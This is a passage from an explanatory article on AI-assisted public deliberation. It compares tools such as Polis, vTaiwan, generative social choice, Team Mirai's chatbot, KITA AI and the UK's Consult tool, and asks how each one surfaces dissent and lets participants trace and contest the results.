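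The number of participants in vTaiwan is uncertain. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2018 that 200,000 people had taken part in discussions, but People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives that figure as the size of the mailing list by 2020.

Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, has said that nobody has used it for a major decision since 2018 (quoted in Noveck, *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*). He says legislators don't take its recommendations seriously because the government has no duty to adopt them. A book passage that volunteers discussed in g0v's chat archive (2024) adds two more causes, the effort each consultation took and the narrow range of subjects. Tang recalls that most of the volunteers switched to pandemic work in 2020 and later returned to more experimental projects on governing AI.

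By 2025 five to seven active volunteers were running vTaiwan without direct government support, and about 50 people attended each event. The volunteers now use Polis partly to find the statements that divide people most, which are then discussed in a second round. In December 2024 they held an event on an anti-fraud law that parliament had passed that July, because they thought legislators had paid too little attention to human rights. They submitted a proposal through Join, the government's petition platform, and it got enough support for a follow-up meeting.

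Join gives citizens a firmer way to reopen a question than vTaiwan does. If a petition collects more than 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part must explain in writing, point by point, why it accepts or rejects the proposal. If the agency rejects it, critics can use those reasons later.

### Do divisive views disappear?

Wichers argues that Polis's design makes divisive views less prominent. Tang presents much the same effect as an advantage, saying that people who can see the map but cannot reply "stop wasting time on the divisive statements".

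In a consultation on Join, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. They split into three camps, which supported caning, opposed it, or thought it too light a punishment. The statements that all three camps supported were about preventing these crimes, and they led to proposals such as fitting alcohol locks to cars. MIT Technology Review concludes that people had realised caning was the wrong question. They may have, but Polis would have produced the same list if all three camps had kept their views on caning and merely agreed on prevention.

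*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) calls such results "illusions of consensus". Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, told Connor that the association gave up Polis after one trial. The "consensus" consisted of statements with no real connection between them, and the association thought agreement had to come from people talking in person. In the Welsh town, 85 per cent support for punctual buses would likewise leave open how to balance punctuality against safety.

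The developers have a good answer to the charge that Polis erases dissent. Its reports list the statements that best distinguish each group, and The Computational Democracy Project says organisers usually pass both the divisive statements and the popular ones on to a later discussion. But a councillor would have to open the full report, and not just read the top of the ranking, to find that seven of the eight residents in the 30mph group expected drivers to miss the sign.

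The way Polis chooses which statement to show next creates a further difficulty. It multiplies several factors, including the share of voters who agree, and squares the result. Other things being equal, a statement that half of voters support is therefore 25 times as likely to appear as one that a tenth support. Polis partly offsets this by favouring new statements and those that help to tell groups apart. A statement with no votes gets 81 times the weight it would have after a great many votes, but after 15 votes it gets only four times that weight. An unpopular warning is therefore likely to be shown early, but if the first voters dislike it, few others may see it.

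### A list with a place for each sizeable group

A council that wanted to see the main positions, and not only their overlap, could ask for several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes a way to choose them. With twenty residents and five statements, each statement should represent four people. A language model looks for a statement that some four residents would all rate highly. The program adds it to the list, sets those four residents aside and repeats the search among the rest until everyone has a statement. The model both writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them.

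The method guarantees some representation to any four residents who would rate the same statement highly. If four drivers would all give 6 out of 7 to an unlisted statement about the road sign, at least one of them must already have an assigned statement that he or she rates 6 or higher. The rule for selecting comments would protect four drivers who approved of the same remark, but this method also limits how many people each statement can represent. If 12 of the 20 residents hold similar views, they should receive about three of the five statements, so the list shows roughly how common each view is.

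The researchers tried the method on Americans' opinions about abortion. Three of the five statements it produced were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. In a trial with 100 people, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. No trial can compare a list with every possible statement, so the researchers compared their list with the statements on a simpler baseline list, and vice versa. The baseline left groups of up to nine people who would all have rated a missing statement 6 but rated the statement representing them lower. The researchers' list did better, but the baseline also passed this test because only a group of at least 20 would break the guarantee.

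The guarantee depends on how well the model predicts ratings. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) calculates how the model's errors weaken it. If the model's predictions can be wrong by β points, and the statements it writes can fall δ points short of the best possible ones, the guarantee may allow a group to lose up to 2β + δ points. If both errors are one point, the loss can reach three points, which is large on a seven-point scale. A group may also have to be larger to qualify for the guarantee.

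Because a list of conflicting statements cannot become policy, the council would still have to choose a speed limit, but it could no longer say that everyone had asked for the same one.

### Leaving the choice to a party or a panel

Before Japan's lower house election of 2026, the chatbot of the new party Team Mirai answered more than 38,000 questions about the party's policies and gathered over 6,000 suggestions, according to Wichers. Voters wanted relief from rising prices, but a significant minority were sceptical of the consumption tax cut that other parties were offering, partly because the tax helps fund social programmes. An AI mediator might have looked for wording that promised both lower prices and secure services. Team Mirai sided with the sceptics and won 11 seats with almost 7 per cent of the vote.

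The result shows that the party found voters who liked what it offered, but not how much the chatbot contributed, because the party might have opposed the tax cut anyway. People who wanted the cut could contest the party's reading of public opinion simply and effectively by voting for somebody else. Voting is less useful to a person whose suggestion was lost before any politician saw it. The party's published code included a list of blocked terms that limited the chatbot's replies on some issues, and the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, had its own restrictions. Wichers could not establish whether the party knew about the blocked terms.

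*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to report disagreement among AI agents rather than people. A language model lists the groups that a policy would affect and creates an agent for each, with its own background and values. The agents debate under formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and it succeeds if nobody answers it. When the agents fail to agree, the system reports that as a finding, along with the reasons for each position and its likely effects under several sets of values.

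KITA AI's designers warn that it is not a consultation, and that a group missing from the first list cannot appear later. They have built a way to test the system on past policy debates but report no results. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that language models could match people in the conduct of a discussion but not in the diversity of their views, and that technical adjustments did not fix this, possibly because models with overlapping training data share assumptions that people would have to argue about. KITA AI's agents may therefore miss some real disputes. The system might still suggest an objection about road signs for the Welsh residents to consider, but whether or not its agents agreed, the council would learn nothing certain about the residents.

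### What governments use

Few governments appear to use AI to produce a consensus. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), produced with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examined 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. The most common tools sorted and summarised what people had written, answered their questions or translated. Most governments were running pilots or one-off projects, with local authorities in the lead. The cases came from desk research, and the OECD cautions that its findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation.

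Summaries could save governments a lot of work. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one that attracts 30,000 responses needs 25 analysts for three months. The government's AI team built a tool called Consult to find the themes in responses. Using it for every consultation would save an estimated £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. In tests on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and saved time, but it was weak at detecting which themes were missing. A tool like this doesn't require anyone to agree, but if it missed the drivers' warning, ministers would be no more likely to hear of it than if a mediator had left it out of a joint statement.

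Polis is also among the cases. More than 18,000 people took part in a national Polis exercise in Finland in 2024, and about 6,000 Austrians used it to comment on a climate assembly's draft recommendations in 2022. The OECD reports how many people took part in each case but not what happened to their opinions. Its figures tend to concern turnout and staff time. In Cambridge, for instance, council staff estimated that AI had halved the time they needed to analyse residents' comments on neighbourhood design. Some of the OECD's descriptions also need checking against the original research. It says that the Habermas Machine served a virtual assembly of 5,734 people, but that was the total number of participants across all the experiments.

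### Checking a summary and reopening the question

Participants can trace a summary if each claim in it leads back to the contributions it is based on. They can contest it if they have a way to object and someone has to respond. The tools differ in how far they allow each, and in how much anyone knows about their effects.

| Tool | What it produces | Does it store dissent? | Can participants trace and contest the result? | Evidence about outcomes |
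|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | One statement | Only if organisers keep the opinions and critiques | They can criticise a draft but cannot see why it won | Experiments measured endorsement and agreement |
| Polis | A map and ranked statements | Yes, with vote counts | They can check the votes more easily than the grouping | Mostly descriptions of cases |
| Generative social choice | A short list of statements | Yes, for large enough groups | They can rate their statement, but a model wrote it | A trial measured how well represented people felt |
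| Team Mirai's chatbot | Questions and suggestions for a party | The party decides what to keep | They can vote for another party | An election result, but no test of the chatbot |
| KITA AI | A report on simulated positions | Yes, but not from real people | It has no human participants | None so far |

Polis is the easiest of these to check because people wrote the statements and anyone with the data can count the votes. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explores adding a language model, which could make Polis harder to check. In one experiment, which Connor describes, Claude summarised a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and then wrote new statements that seemed likely to win agreement. The developers imagined that participants could vote on these like any other statements, which would also test the summary. But an "agree" vote would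 not show that anyone in the consultation had argued for a statement, only that the voter liked it.

The volunteers at vTaiwan saw how a small change of wording can distort an opinion when they asked an AI to remove emotional language from comments on the anti-fraud law. Some comments contained a Chinese word that can mean either an ordinary driver or a person who withdraws stolen money for a gang. The AI replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused other participants. The volunteers now insist on human review, and participants vote on whether AI summaries describe each camp accurately. A council that copied this vote should let each camp approve its own description, because if all 20 Welsh residents voted together, the 12 who favour 20mph could approve a false account of what the other 8 believe.

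Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, propose building "meaningful frictions" into AI tools, interruptions that slow people down and prompt them to question the system's output. They tried this in workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024. Four workshops cannot show whether people catch more errors this way, and people can also get used to interruptions and click through them, as they do with cookie notices. The OECD recommends a more formal procedure through which citizens can seek redress for grievances.

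Whether a council looks at a question again depends on rules such as Join's duty to respond, or on a review clause like the one in Ireland's abortion law, not on which of these tools it used. But the tool affects how much information a review can draw on. After two years of the split limit, the Welsh council could put the old Polis statement about the sign to residents again, alongside the collision figures, and see whether the 20mph group still rejected it.
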